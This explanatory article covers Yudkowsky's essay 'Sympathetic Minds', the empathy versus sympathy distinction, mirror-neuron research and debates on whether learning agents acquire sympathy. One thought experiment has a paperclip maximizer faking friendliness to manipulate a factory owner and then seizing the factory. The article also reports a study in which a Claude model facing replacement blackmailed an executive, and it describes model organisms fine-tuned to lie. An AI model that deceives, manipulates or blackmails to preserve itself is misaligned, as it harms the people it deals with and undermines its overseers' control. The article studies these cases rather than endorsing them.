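# Yudkowsky's "Sympathetic Minds": empathy and sympathy as contingent features of intelligence

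## What the 2009 essay argues

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the short essay *Sympathetic Minds* on 19 January 2009. It contrasts two ways of dealing with a person. Someone who sees another human being in pain will usually wince, and the wince is a reason to help. Another kind of agent might regard the same sufferer as a machine with levers, some useful and others dangerous to pull. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent need not be stupid, confused, or even hostile, and that it could predict the person very well without having any reaction like the wince.

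The essay belongs to a series of posts called Fun Theory, in which Yudkowsky asked what would make a future worth living in. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a wiki entry on the forum that now hosts the posts, describes the field as the study of how to design for fun in a future society, and lists among its questions whether we would ever run out of fun. The name is jokey, but the worry behind it was real. Critics of life extension and human enhancement had objected that a life with every problem solved would be dull, and few writers had described a utopia that anyone would want to live in. The essay later appeared in a book, as part of the sequence *Value Theory*. It fits better there because it is less about fun than about which minds would value anything we value.

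### Maximizers and their values

Yudkowsky was writing for people who had read the earlier posts, and several of the terms need explaining.

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score on a fixed measure of outcomes. Yudkowsky had laid out the machinery in November 2007, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. It has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome if the agent takes a particular action. For every action *a* the agent adds up, over all outcomes *o*,

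$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

and then takes the action with the largest total. The paperclip maximizer is the stock example. It is an imagined agent of this type for which *U(o)* is simply the number of paperclips in the outcome. Given a choice between a certain thousand paperclips and an even chance of three thousand or none, it gambles, because half of three thousand is more than a thousand. What happens to any people along the way makes no difference unless it changes the count.

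The utility function scores states of the world, not the agent's feelings about them. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who insists that a mother looks after her son only for the pleasant belief that he is doing well. But mothers have died pushing their children out of the way of trucks, even though dying would prevent them from enjoying that belief. The philosopher then argues that such a mother must at least have attached more importance to that choice than to the others. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses the expected utility of actions with the utility of outcomes. The mother took the action she ranked highest, but that doesn't show what outcome she was aiming for, which could have been a living son. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer aims for paperclips, and whether it gets any satisfaction from them is a separate matter.

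The 2007 post also separates terminal values, things wanted for their own sake, from instrumental values, things wanted for what they bring about. A change in beliefs about the facts changes instrumental values but not terminal ones. If your sister has pneumonia, you want to give her penicillin because you expect it to cure her. If you came to believe that penicillin would kill her, you would fight to keep it away from her, because you would still want her to live.

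Two general claims underlie the essay. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) gave it that formulation in *The Superintelligent Will*, three years after Yudkowsky's essay, and used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Someone who thinks a fully *rational* being would have to care about others can therefore still accept the thesis, so long as a being could plan superbly without being fully rational. The second claim, complexity of value, is that no single simple principle captures what humans value. Yudkowsky's *Fun Theory*, the title page of the series, places the whole project under complexity of value.

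### Why sympathy came up

The day before *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky posted *In Praise of Boredom*, which opens with a very short list of the most important human qualities: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, because human nature is immensely complicated and nobody knows what would change if a single emotion disappeared. Still, he writes that losing just one of the three would remove most of the expected value of the future. Later that month he broadened this into the claim now known as the fragility of value, that leaving out even one part of human value can make a future nearly worthless. By the same reasoning, we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these three qualities.

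Most of that post is about boredom, and the essay on sympathy follows the same reasoning. Yudkowsky accepts that every agent has to divide its effort between exploiting the best method it knows and exploring for a better one, but he denies that it needs boredom to do so. A paperclip maximizer would devote some resources to the search for better methods. As the search turned up less and less, it would move those resources into production and use the best known method for the rest of time. For humans, however, novelty has become a terminal value. Ancestors who explored did better, and their descendants inherited an urge to explore even when it doesn't help.

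Yudkowsky then imagines a civilization without the urge. Its members might all spend their lives on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had ever discovered, and perhaps leave nonsentient AIs to look for a better one. They would be intelligent and would be missing nothing by their own standards, but we would find their civilization worthless, or close to it. In this example, an emotion helps us do something that any agent needs to do, but an agent with a different design can do it without the emotion, and something we care about is lost. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sympathy, which helps us deal with other minds.

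Both posts use the words "raman" and "varelse" from Orson Scott Card's 1986 novel *Speaker for the Dead*. Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, a scholar of international relations, quotes the passage that defines them in Duck of Minerva's *Communities and otherness* (2012). Card distinguishes four grades of foreigner. An utlanning is a human from another city or country, and a framling is a human from another world. A raman is a stranger of another species whom we recognize as human. The varelse are the true aliens, with whom no conversation is possible. Yudkowsky complains that nobody, including Card, has defined the last two well. He roughly defines ramen (his spelling) as aliens you can get along with, and varelse as aliens with whom there is no reason to bother trying.

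Card separates raman from varelse by whether we can converse with them, and Jackson quotes a remark from the novel that when we declare a species raman, it is we who have passed a threshold of moral maturity. Yudkowsky instead separates them by how their minds work. He describes aliens who could negotiate treaties with us, and so could presumably converse with us, but he still counts them as varelse because they would feel nothing for us.

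### The argument

Yudkowsky gives "empathy" and "sympathy" narrow meanings. Empathy is a method of predicting other people's behavior. A person might work out a car or the law of gravity from scratch, but a brain is too complex to work out that way in a lifetime. Since people's brains are very similar, though, you can make your own behave like someone else's and observe the result. To guess how a colleague will take bad news, you imagine getting the news yourself.

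Sympathy is the additional tendency to be rewarded by another's pleasure and hurt by another's pain, which moves one to help. Yudkowsky's example is a bystander who has not taken sides in a war and who winces at a picture of a dead child regardless of the caption.

Many people use the words differently. Under *[SEQ RERUN] Sympathetic Minds*, a repost of the essay for discussion, one reader said they had learned almost the opposite, that empathy is feeling what the other person feels, and sympathy is knowing that they feel bad and caring about it without feeling bad yourself. In Yudkowsky's sense, someone could have excellent empathy without caring about anyone.

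Put as numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans predict other minds by imitating them.
2. Human sympathy evolved on top of that imitating machinery.
3. An AI can predict other minds without imitating them.
4. An expected utility maximizer has no use for shared feeling as such.
5. So intelligence does not guarantee sympathy.

Yudkowsky cites mirror neurons as evidence for his claim about human prediction. These nerve cells are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. He thinks the evolutionary step from imitation to sympathy was short, and that sympathy was useful for looking after relatives and keeping allies.

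Yudkowsky's claim about how an AI could predict humans starts from the inflexibility of brains. If you walk into a dark room, you can't lend your visual cortex to your hearing until the lights come on, but a computer program can shut down vision, use the freed capacity for sound, and swap the old program back in later. An AI that needed to predict a human could similarly set up a separate model, perhaps running on quite different algorithms that suit humans better, and keep it isolated from its own workings. Imitation would be a worse engineering choice because it would mix data about someone else with the AI's own state of mind. Yudkowsky describes the separate model as "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger."

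Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not need to share the human feelings it predicts, even if it depended on human cooperation. His example is a paperclip maximizer too weak to get its paperclips without human help. It could win people's goodwill by modeling their reactions and doing whatever leaves them well disposed toward it. It might even display a smile whenever it made paperclips, if this helped it manipulate people who took it for a friend, but it would not feel happy. Yudkowsky says happiness belongs to reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by reward become more likely. A strict expected utility maximizer has no such reward. It works out which action leads to the most paperclips and takes that action.

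In the terms of the 2007 post, human goodwill has only instrumental value for this agent, so the agent will behave well only while doing so is useful. If it found a way to make more paperclips without human help, it would have no reason to please anyone.

Yudkowsky concedes that such a mind is hard to picture, and warns against imagining hatred of an enemy instead, which human brains have a mode for. He recommends imagining *yourself* as the machine with levers, and making the machine something like a woodsaw, because we have instincts about machines shaped like people. Some levers make it put out coins, and others might make it fire a bullet. Its internal state persists, so the operator has to pull the levers in the right order, and a good operator might know a great deal about that state. But to the operator, the machine is a complicated causal system with nothing mental about it. Yudkowsky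 suggests studying natural selection as a real process that is equally unsympathetic. Fatally wounded animals go on hurting after the pain has stopped serving any reproductive purpose, because an anesthetic would serve no reproductive purpose either.

Of the four premises, the conclusion depends most on those about AI prediction and utility maximizers. To show that intelligence doesn't guarantee sympathy, Yudkowsky needs only one possible agent that is intelligent but lacks sympathy, and these premises are enough to describe one. The premises about human brains explain why such an agent seems so implausible to us. On Yudkowsky's account, humans use the same brain machinery to understand people and to care about them, so we naturally assume that anything good at understanding must also care.

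### Possible or common?

The essay argues that intelligence does not guarantee sympathy. A single unsympathetic intelligence among millions of kind ones would be enough to make this true. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that sympathy is rare, which would require knowing how minds come about and how often the process produces sympathetic ones. He says it is "not impossible" that a significant fraction of intelligent, evolved alien species have sympathy, since evolution produced mirror neurons here and could well produce them elsewhere.

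Readers can easily mistake one claim for the other. *[SEQ RERUN] Sympathetic Minds* summarizes the essay as saying that human-style sympathy "would not be expected to arise" in an arbitrary expected utility maximizer, and that most such agents would treat other agents as complex systems to model or optimize. This goes beyond saying that minds without sympathy are possible, but it applies only to artificial maximizers with more or less random goals, not to evolved creatures. Bostrom similarly writes that an alien from an intelligent social species might well show in-group loyalty or resent free-riders, whereas an artificial mind need not care about these things at all. He adds that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a goal of one's choice would be easy.

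Yudkowsky argues that unsympathetic aliens might cooperate with us but would never be our friends. They might trade with us, keep treaties out of a calculated fear of reprisal, and even cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But they would see us only as means to an end, and they would treat others of their own kind the same way, without any sense that they were missing something. This is a narrower claim than that unsympathetic minds are dangerous, and Yudkowsky does not offer sympathy as the way to make AI safe. In the comments, he says that a safe AI need not have human sympathy at all.

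## Empathy: predicting a mind by imitating it

Two of Yudkowsky's premises are that humans predict other minds by imitating them and that an AI would not have to. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about the first for decades. The second was close to pure speculation in 2009, when machines could hardly predict people at all, but language models now provide some evidence about it.

### Simulation and theory

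*Sympathetic Minds* describes how people can predict what someone else will do by using their own brain as a model, without knowing how brains work. Philosophers call this simulation theory. Robert Gordon introduced it in 1986, and according to *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026), he claimed that humans often explain what others do by putting themselves in the other's place. Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman connected the theory to mirror neurons in 1998. In a typical version, you feed pretend beliefs and desires into your own decision-making and attribute the resulting decision to the other person instead of acting on it.

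The rival view, usually called theory-theory, holds that we predict what others will do by applying general knowledge about people, most of which we never put into words. For example, we know that people look for things where they last saw them, and that people who have just lost a job worry about money. On this view, you predict a colleague's reaction to bad news from general patterns, roughly as you predict the weather, and you don't need to consider how you would react yourself.

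Simulation theory and theory-theory are hard to tell apart by experiment. In the Sally-Anne test, a doll puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second doll moves it. Young children tend to say that the first doll will look in the new place. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) puts the age at which children develop an understanding of other minds at between four and six. A simulation theorist can say that the younger child failed to set aside their own knowledge before running the simulation, while a theory-theorist can say that the child has not yet learned that beliefs can be false. Many philosophers now accept some mixture of the two theories.

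Yudkowsky claims that humans can reach a good hypothesis about a mind only by imitating it. This seems too strong, and simulation theory doesn't need it. No one could work out a theory of human psychology alone in one lifetime, but evolution may have supplied part of it, and children learn more from adults who talk constantly about what people want and think. We can also predict people in cases where imitation would mislead us. For example, someone who enjoys heights can foresee that a phobic friend will refuse to cross a high bridge. A safer premise is that humans predict other minds *partly* by imitating them.

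If our sympathy depends on imitating other minds, it could weaken as we come to understand people as mechanisms. Wei Dai raises this possibility in *What if sympathy depends on anthropomorphizing?*, which quotes the essay. One reader replied that people understood him pretty well and still sympathized with him.

### What mirror neurons do

In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that researchers had recorded mirror neurons directly in primates and had consistent neuroimaging evidence for them in humans. The primate recordings have held up, but they show a narrower response than the word "mirror" suggests. Gregory Hickok's *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009) reviews the most detailed early study, in which mirror neurons made up 17% of the sampled cells in part of F5, an area of the macaque's frontal cortex that helps control the hand and mouth. About half responded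 to only one type of action, most often grasping. The cells did not respond to mimed grasping with no object present, or to faces and gestures with emotional meaning, the kind of signal that makes a person wince.

Even the monkey's motor system responds somewhat differently to watching an action than to doing it. Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, tested 64 F5 neurons that send signals towards the spinal cord. About half changed their activity while the monkey watched an experimenter grip an object. But 17 of the 64 stopped firing completely, although they fired when the monkey itself grasped food. The researchers speculate that this suppression helps to stop the monkey from moving while it watches.

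Hickok's main complaint is about interpretation. The popular theory held that a monkey understands a grasp *because* its own grasping cells fire. If so, disrupting F5 should damage a monkey's perception of grasping as well as its ability to grasp, but nobody had reported damage to perception. Supporters pointed out that some mirror neurons (15%) also fire at the sound of an action, such as a peanut shell cracking, and took this as a sign that the cells encode what the action means. Hickok's simpler explanation is that the monkey has learned to associate the sound with the movement. He was also unimpressed by the early human evidence. In one brain-scanning study, watching an action produced activity in Broca's region, in the frontal lobe, but this did not overlap with the activity produced when people grasped something themselves.

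Better human evidence came soon afterwards, in 2010, when Mukamel and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in neurosurgical patients. Some of these neurons responded both to performing an action and to seeing it. The main question is now what mirror neurons contribute rather than whether humans have them, and most results suggest a limited role. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (Heyes and Catmur, 2022) concludes from brain imaging, brain stimulation and studies of patients that mirror-neuron areas help to distinguish one type of grip from another but not to infer what the person intends. *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* (Thompson, Bird and Catmur, 2022) draws the same distinction. Defenders of a larger role reply that intentions affect the movement itself, since a hand that grasps food to eat it may move differently from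 one that grasps it to put it away.

Heyes and Catmur do find strong evidence that these areas play a causal role in copying body movements. They also think mirror neurons get their properties through ordinary learning, when we see and perform the same action at the same time. BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* gives synchronized dancing and a parent's imitation of a child as examples, and quotes Heyes saying it is "very easy to make mirror neurons."

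Shared feelings may involve other parts of the brain. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy*, a review, distinguishes a sensorimotor mirror system from an emotional one. It lists the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are active in pain, among the additional areas. But it says only that mirroring may be related to how we process other people's pain.

All this weakens the essay's evolutionary story more than its claim about empathy. Yudkowsky claims that people predict each other by simulation, which the brain could do without mirror neurons. If humans instead rely on a learned theory, his conclusion that empathy is a contingent feature of intelligence would be easier to defend, because humans themselves would predict other minds without copying them. The evolutionary story is more vulnerable because it treats sympathy as a short step from mirror neurons that were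 already in place. Cells that distinguish one grip from another are further from a sympathetic response to pain than the essay supposed.

### Predicting a human without copying one

Humans use imitation as a shortcut for predicting each other, but an AI might not need it. It could learn from the records of millions of people, even if it closely resembled none of them.

Language models are a partial test of this idea. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) points out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a system that predicts text well will probably benefit from representing frustration, even if it has never been a customer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match humans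 on many tests of reasoning about other minds, and that the tested models represent what a character in a story believes separately from what the reader knows.

That ability is uneven. According to the same work, small changes to a test can make the models answer incorrectly, and their representations of other people's beliefs change with wording that should make no difference. *Understanding Large Language Models* adds that published tests may have leaked into the training data, and that a test designed for humans may not show the same thing about a machine. Still, the premise requires only that something very unlike a brain can learn to predict people, which now looks secure. It doesn't require a perfect model of people, or one that works as ours does.

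Suppose a paperclip maximizer had such a model. The following numbers are invented purely as an illustration. The agent wants a deal with a factory owner that is worth 1,000 paperclips, and it gets nothing if the deal falls through. Its model gives a 0.9 chance of agreement if it smiles and 0.4 if it doesn't:

$$EU(\text{smile}) = 0.9 \times 1000 = 900$$

$$EU(\text{no smile}) = 0.4 \times 1000 = 400$$

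So it smiles. Then it finds a way to seize the factory, with a 0.95 chance of getting 5,000 paperclips and otherwise none:

$$EU(\text{seize}) = 0.95 \times 5000 = 4750$$

Now the agent seizes the factory. The owner's pain affects this calculation only by changing the probabilities. An owner in pain might fight back, making the seizure less likely to succeed, but the chance of success would have to fall below 0.18 (900 divided by 5,000) for the deal to be better. If an anesthetic would spare the owner's pain but leave the 0.95 unchanged, the agent would not give up a single paperclip to provide it. A more accurate model of the owner's feelings would improve the agent's estimates, but it would not give the agent a reason to care about those feelings.

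### The human parallel

One reader asked whether Yudkowsky had described a human sociopath. Yudkowsky answered that the hypothesis would be that sociopaths have empathy but not sympathy.

This fits the familiar picture of psychopathy, in which someone reads other people well enough to charm and exploit them but is barely moved by their distress. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, also say that the two abilities can occur separately in humans, and that a person may recognize distress without offering support. They use "cognitive empathy" for identifying what someone feels and "affective empathy" for responding appropriately. Neither term quite matches the essay's, because a person can respond appropriately without feeling anything.

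The familiar picture doesn't settle how psychopaths predict other people. Yudkowsky's hypothesis implies that they run the simulation and are unmoved by the result. They might instead rely on learned rules about what frightened or flattered people do. In that case they would have neither empathy nor sympathy in his sense, and would be a human example of the direct modeling he expected from an AI. Either way, the parallel with the paperclip maximizer is imperfect, because psychopaths have fears and pleasures of their own to draw on when imagining someone else's, and the maximizer has none.

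A lack of concern for others is also an imperfect predictor of bad behavior. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) compares people with language models that researchers had fine-tuned towards psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian traits. The psychopathic models told an average of 1.53 deceptive lies, compared with 1.03 for the baseline models, but the narcissistic models told the most, at 1.62. Among the human participants, too, deceptive lying was most strongly associated with narcissism. These results give little evidence about whether anyone understood or cared about the other party's feelings, because they measure only lying.

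Bollepally and colleagues looked for a gap between recognizing an emotion and responding to it in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They gave it descriptions of situations, each labeled with one of ten emotions, and trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the model's internal activity. The best classifier was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for chance and 54.6% for a classifier that saw only the words. They then scored the user's message and the model's reply for similarity to the user's emotion. The average score fell from 0.239 for the message to 0.125 for the reply. It fell most for "angry" and "furious" and rose slightly for "grateful."

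So the model represented the emotion but only partly carried it into the reply. This may not be a failure of empathy in any sense, because a good reply to a furious person is usually calm, and a calm, helpful reply would also lower the score.

### One representation for self and other

Yudkowsky assumed that a well-designed AI would keep its model of a human separate from its own workings, but some artificial networks do not.

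In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks on a game with two identical characters, Frog and Toad. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character that runs out is stuck until it catches a fly or gets help. The screen scrolls only if both keep moving, so each has a practical reason to rescue the other. Wyrick generated about six million game states by random play, labeled each with a roughly optimal move for Frog, and trained the networks to reproduce the labels. To find mirror-like neurons, Wyrick measured how much each neuron's activity rose when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and took the smaller of the two increases.

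One network had two hidden layers of 17 neurons and chose the labeled move 92% of the time. Four of its first-layer neurons responded to either character's distress. One of these had an average activation of about 0.003 when neither character was in distress, roughly 0.04 to 0.05 when only one was, and 0.13 when both were.

The result is suggestive, but the game's design makes it more likely. Frog and Toad have different codes when they hop, but the same code, 9, when they are in distress, so a neuron that only detects a 9 will look like a mirror neuron. The mirror-like pattern also peaked early in training and then weakened as the networks made fewer errors, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would have predicted for a system under pressure to perform. The circuit that drew almost entirely on the four mirror-like neurons led to *leap*, a move Frog uses to save itself. Both circuits that led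 to *help* also used neurons that distinguished Frog's distress from Toad's.

Kuhn and colleagues built imitation in deliberately. They first trained an agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. A second system started from that agent's learned parameters, paid a penalty for moving away from them, and watched another agent whose goal was to reach the lower-left edge. The system had to predict what would happen next on the assumption that something like itself was choosing the actions:

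$$p^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, A) = \sum_{i} P(a_i)\, q'(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_i)$$

Here *P(a)* is the probability that the watched agent takes action *a*, and *q′* is the system's expectation of where that action leads. A decoy moved at random as a distraction. Over five runs, the system learned to imitate the real agent far better than a random walk would, and after 35 episodes it was approaching the real agent's own score. This shows that simulation can work in a machine, but not that it beats direct modeling, because the system was compared with a random walk and the watched agent, not with a system that learned about the other agent from scratch. The task was also small and easy, with one real agent, one decoy, a fully visible grid, and a starting agent of very similar design.

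Sofroniew and colleagues studied a much larger system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found directions in its internal activity for each one. To compare how it represents self and other, they used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. The model represented the current speaker's emotion in nearly the same way whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and represented the other speaker's emotion along almost unrelated directions. This pattern persisted when the researchers renamed the two "Person 1" and "Person 2." So Claude uses the same features for its own character's emotions and for a user's, but distinguishes the speaker from the listener.

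The model also does not simply copy the user's mood. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" direction was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was a safe 1,000, even though the reported mood was the same.

Yet the model's knowledge of human emotions also affects its conduct. In one test, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant who learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" direction, which they had derived from stories about other characters, blackmail became substantially more common. Strengthening "calm" made it rarer. The researchers stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything. But the results are close to the "risk and mess" that Yudkowsky warned would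 come from mixing another mind's data with one's own.

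## Sympathy: whether it comes with empathy or needs a cause of its own

Yudkowsky treats human sympathy as a product of evolution that a paperclip maximizer would have no use for. Some later writers think sympathy could arise in any agent that learns what is rewarding, even if evolution never selected for it. Others reply that such an agent would soon lose its sympathy unless something maintained it.

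### Kin, allies and strangers

*Sympathetic Minds* begins its evolutionary account of sympathy with the family. A mother who smiles when her child smiles and winces when it winces will help the child in many kinds of situation. Among our ancestors, what relatives wanted was usually related to their chances of reproducing, so natural selection favored the urge to share their feelings. Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not produce a more abstract desire for relatives to get what they want because this would have needed a whole definition of "wanting," whereas the mirroring machinery already existed. Evolution proceeds by small, useful steps, and going from imitating a feeling to sharing it took only a small one.

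Sympathy then extended to allies. Yudkowsky thinks the most formidable human is often the one who can call on the most friends. Someone who is pleased whenever a friend is pleased will do many more kinds of favor than someone with only a specific urge to bring allies food, like the vampire bats that donate blood to one another. Someone who winces when friends wince will also avoid making them angry. Yudkowsky adds that people need to be able to switch sympathy off to kill their enemies without a qualm.

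Yudkowsky tentatively suggests that humans feel sympathy by default. Some cultures help strangers and others eat them, and he guesses that people need explicit instruction to eat strangers rather than to help them, though he admits he knows little anthropology. One reader called this optimistic and suggested instead that we may feel nothing for strangers until we imagine ourselves in their place.

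Some evidence favors Yudkowsky's guess. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) describes a brain-recording study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian adolescents. Both groups at first responded to people on either side of the conflict, then suppressed the response to the other side. Millidge also points to research on genocide, which has typically found that mass murder requires a long period of dehumanizing the victims. That would hardly be necessary if people began by feeling nothing for them. But neither finding shows whether the default is inborn or learned in early childhood.

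The benefits of helping relatives and allies explain why sympathy would spread once it existed. The explanation of how it began depends on the "short step," which the later findings on mirror neurons weaken.

### Sympathy as a learning error

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks sympathy began as a side effect of how brains learn. He uses the word "empathy" for responding to other people's emotions as if they were one's own, which Yudkowsky calls sympathy.

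He argues that the brain needs a learned reward model because it gets only a few basic reward signals, from things such as food and injury, but has to judge countless situations it has never met. The model estimates from past rewards how rewarding a new situation will be. It works on the brain's internal description of a situation, and similar situations have similar descriptions. "I am in pain" and "someone is in pain" have a lot in common, so a reward model that has learned to rate the first as bad may rate the second as bad too, even if all of the agent's basic rewards are selfish.

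An agent could avoid this error by learning every concept twice, once for itself and once for others, but Millidge thinks this would take at least twice the storage and data. He expects sympathy to vary in degree and to be strongest towards those most like oneself. People do feel more for their own group and for species closely related to ours. This supports his view only weakly, because an explanation based on kin and allies also predicts favoritism towards one's own group.

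Millidge exempts pure utility maximizers such as AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. He thinks AIXI could simulate your mind perfectly and feel nothing if it caused you distress, because it can apply its utility function directly to an unfamiliar situation instead of guessing the situation's value from past rewards. Millidge therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about maximizers, but he thinks real agents will rarely have a utility function that covers every possible situation. They will have to learn one, and may develop sympathy in the process. He is hopeful about AIs trained on human text, which might represent human experiences as similar to their own, but he notes that a program in a data center has a very different kind of existence from ours.

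Yudkowsky made much the same distinction when he wrote that happiness belongs to reinforcement learning and not to expected utility maximization. A reader objected that the two kinds of agent converge as they become more capable, so maximizing happiness and maximizing expected utility are deeply similar. If the reader is right, this is a bigger problem for Millidge than for Yudkowsky, because a learning agent approaches the ideal by correcting its mistakes, and on Millidge's account sympathy starts out as a mistake that the agent might correct.

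### Evidence from rats and mice

If Millidge is right, almost all mammals should show some sympathy, and several experiments suggest that rodents do. Russell Church reported in 1959 that rats trained to press a lever for food pressed it less when a rat in the next cage received electric shocks, although the effect soon wore off. In 2006 Dale Langford and colleagues found that mice in pain writhed more if a cagemate beside them was also in pain, but not if the other mouse was a stranger.

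Rats also help each other. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, cites two examples. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats in a maze chose the arm that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed another rat from a restraint, but only if they were friendly towards it. In that study, rats raised from birth with a different strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own.

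These findings don't decide between the two accounts, since both predict some sympathy in rats. The effect in Church's experiment faded, as it would if sympathy were an error that experience corrects, but the rats could also have simply got used to the situation. The restraint study counts against a simple version of Millidge's theory in which physical resemblance determines who gets sympathy. Byrnes offers a more basic explanation for the helping. Rats may squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats may find the sound rewarding in itself, so they could help without imitating or understanding anyone.

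### Tofu and feta

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes objects to Millidge that my reward model will easily learn to tell "I am eating tofu" from "Ahmed is eating tofu", because only the first relieves my hunger. He compares this to learning the difference between tofu and feta. They look alike and can both be picked up with a fork, but people who have tasted both form separate opinions of them, and nobody likes feta because they like tofu. Byrnes accepts that a reward may at first carry over from one's own experiences to other people's. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but it would soon learn that other people's hugs bring it nothing.

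A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a reward model predicts reward from two things, whether someone is comfortable and whether that person is me:

$$\text{predicted reward} = a \cdot \text{comfort} + b \cdot (\text{comfort} \times \text{self})$$

Comfort is 1 when the person is comfortable, and self is 1 for me and 0 for anyone else. Both weights start at zero. At first the model learns only from my own comfort, which brings a reward of 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. Both inputs are 1 here, so the weights rise together until they add up to 1, at *a* = *b* = 0.5. If the model now meets someone else's comfort for the first time, it predicts

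$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

This is Millidge's spillover. But suppose other people's comfort repeatedly brings me a reward of 0, while my own still brings 1. The prediction for other people depends only on *a*, so experiencing their comfort lowers *a*. Experiencing my own then raises *a* + *b* back toward 1. Only *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 fit both kinds of experience. If the two kinds alternate and each relevant weight moves by a fifth of the error each time, the prediction for someone else's comfort falls below 0.05 after 24 rounds.

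Two things could prevent this. If the model never learned from its errors about other people, *a* would stay at 0.5. If other people's comfort really brought me a reward of, say, 0.3, the weights would settle at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7.

One commenter suggested that social life could supply such a reward without any special mechanism. In a species whose young can't look after themselves, the well-being of others often predicts your own. Byrnes replied that people drop habits that no longer serve them. He was forbidden to drive as a child, but started without hesitation once he was old enough. Kindness that rests on self-interest would likewise end when it no longer served that interest. Such kindness would be an instrumental value, which even a paperclip maximizer could have.

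Adults still wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach, and Byrnes has to explain why they don't unlearn it. He suggests that tensing up needlessly does little harm, while failing to tense before a real blow could cause serious injury. The reflex might therefore persist even with fifty needless winces for every useful one. A tendency to make large sacrifices is less likely to persist for this reason, yet people sometimes change their whole lives for others.

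Millidge had already answered a similar objection from Byrnes in 2023. He agreed that people become less sensitive with repeated exposure. He suggested that where the response lasts, another part of the brain may check whether it concerns a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment. Millidge thus concedes most of Byrnes's point, and both now think that lasting sympathy needs some further mechanism and that similar representations of self and other may be one of its ingredients.

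### Sympathy Reward

Byrnes has proposed such a mechanism. He divides the brain into a part that learns and an innate part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that sends reward signals. The difficulty is that the innate part cannot access the meaning of learned concepts. It can respond to pain or sugar, but evolution could not have wired it to recognize the thought that Ahmed is happy.

His solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, starts with innate detectors for things like faces and voices. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about another person." For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from the state of one's own body. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment probably concerns the other person. A predictor trained on one's own feelings then registers that idea as pleasure or displeasure. This predictor learns only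 while attention is on one's own body, so experience with other people never corrects it, and it corresponds to the model in the two-weight example whose *a* stays at 0.5.

The response then depends on a friend-or-enemy setting. If the other person counts as a friend, their pleasure produces a reward and their displeasure a punishment. For an enemy, these effects are reversed, and the result is spite. The response is also stronger when more seems to be at stake, so most people react more to their boss's mood than to a neighbor's.

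In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the output for friends "Sympathy Reward." Because this is a real reward, learning reinforces concern for friends instead of erasing it. It also works at a distance, so you can feel bad about a friend who is suffering in another country. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, you could solve the problem by closing your eyes, so the brain also has to make it unpleasant to *know* that one is nearby.

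The mechanism has some unattractive side effects. Since a friend's suffering is unpleasant, you can feel better by helping, but also by looking away or by persuading yourself that the friend is fine, doesn't matter much or is really an enemy. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering than that they avoid it. He thinks part of the answer is a separate reward for being liked and admired, which makes it pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate. Sympathy can also go to things that can't benefit from it, such as teddy bears, and it gives other people a reason to exaggerate their distress. It even creates some pressure to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against their wishes, although the desire for approval usually prevents this.

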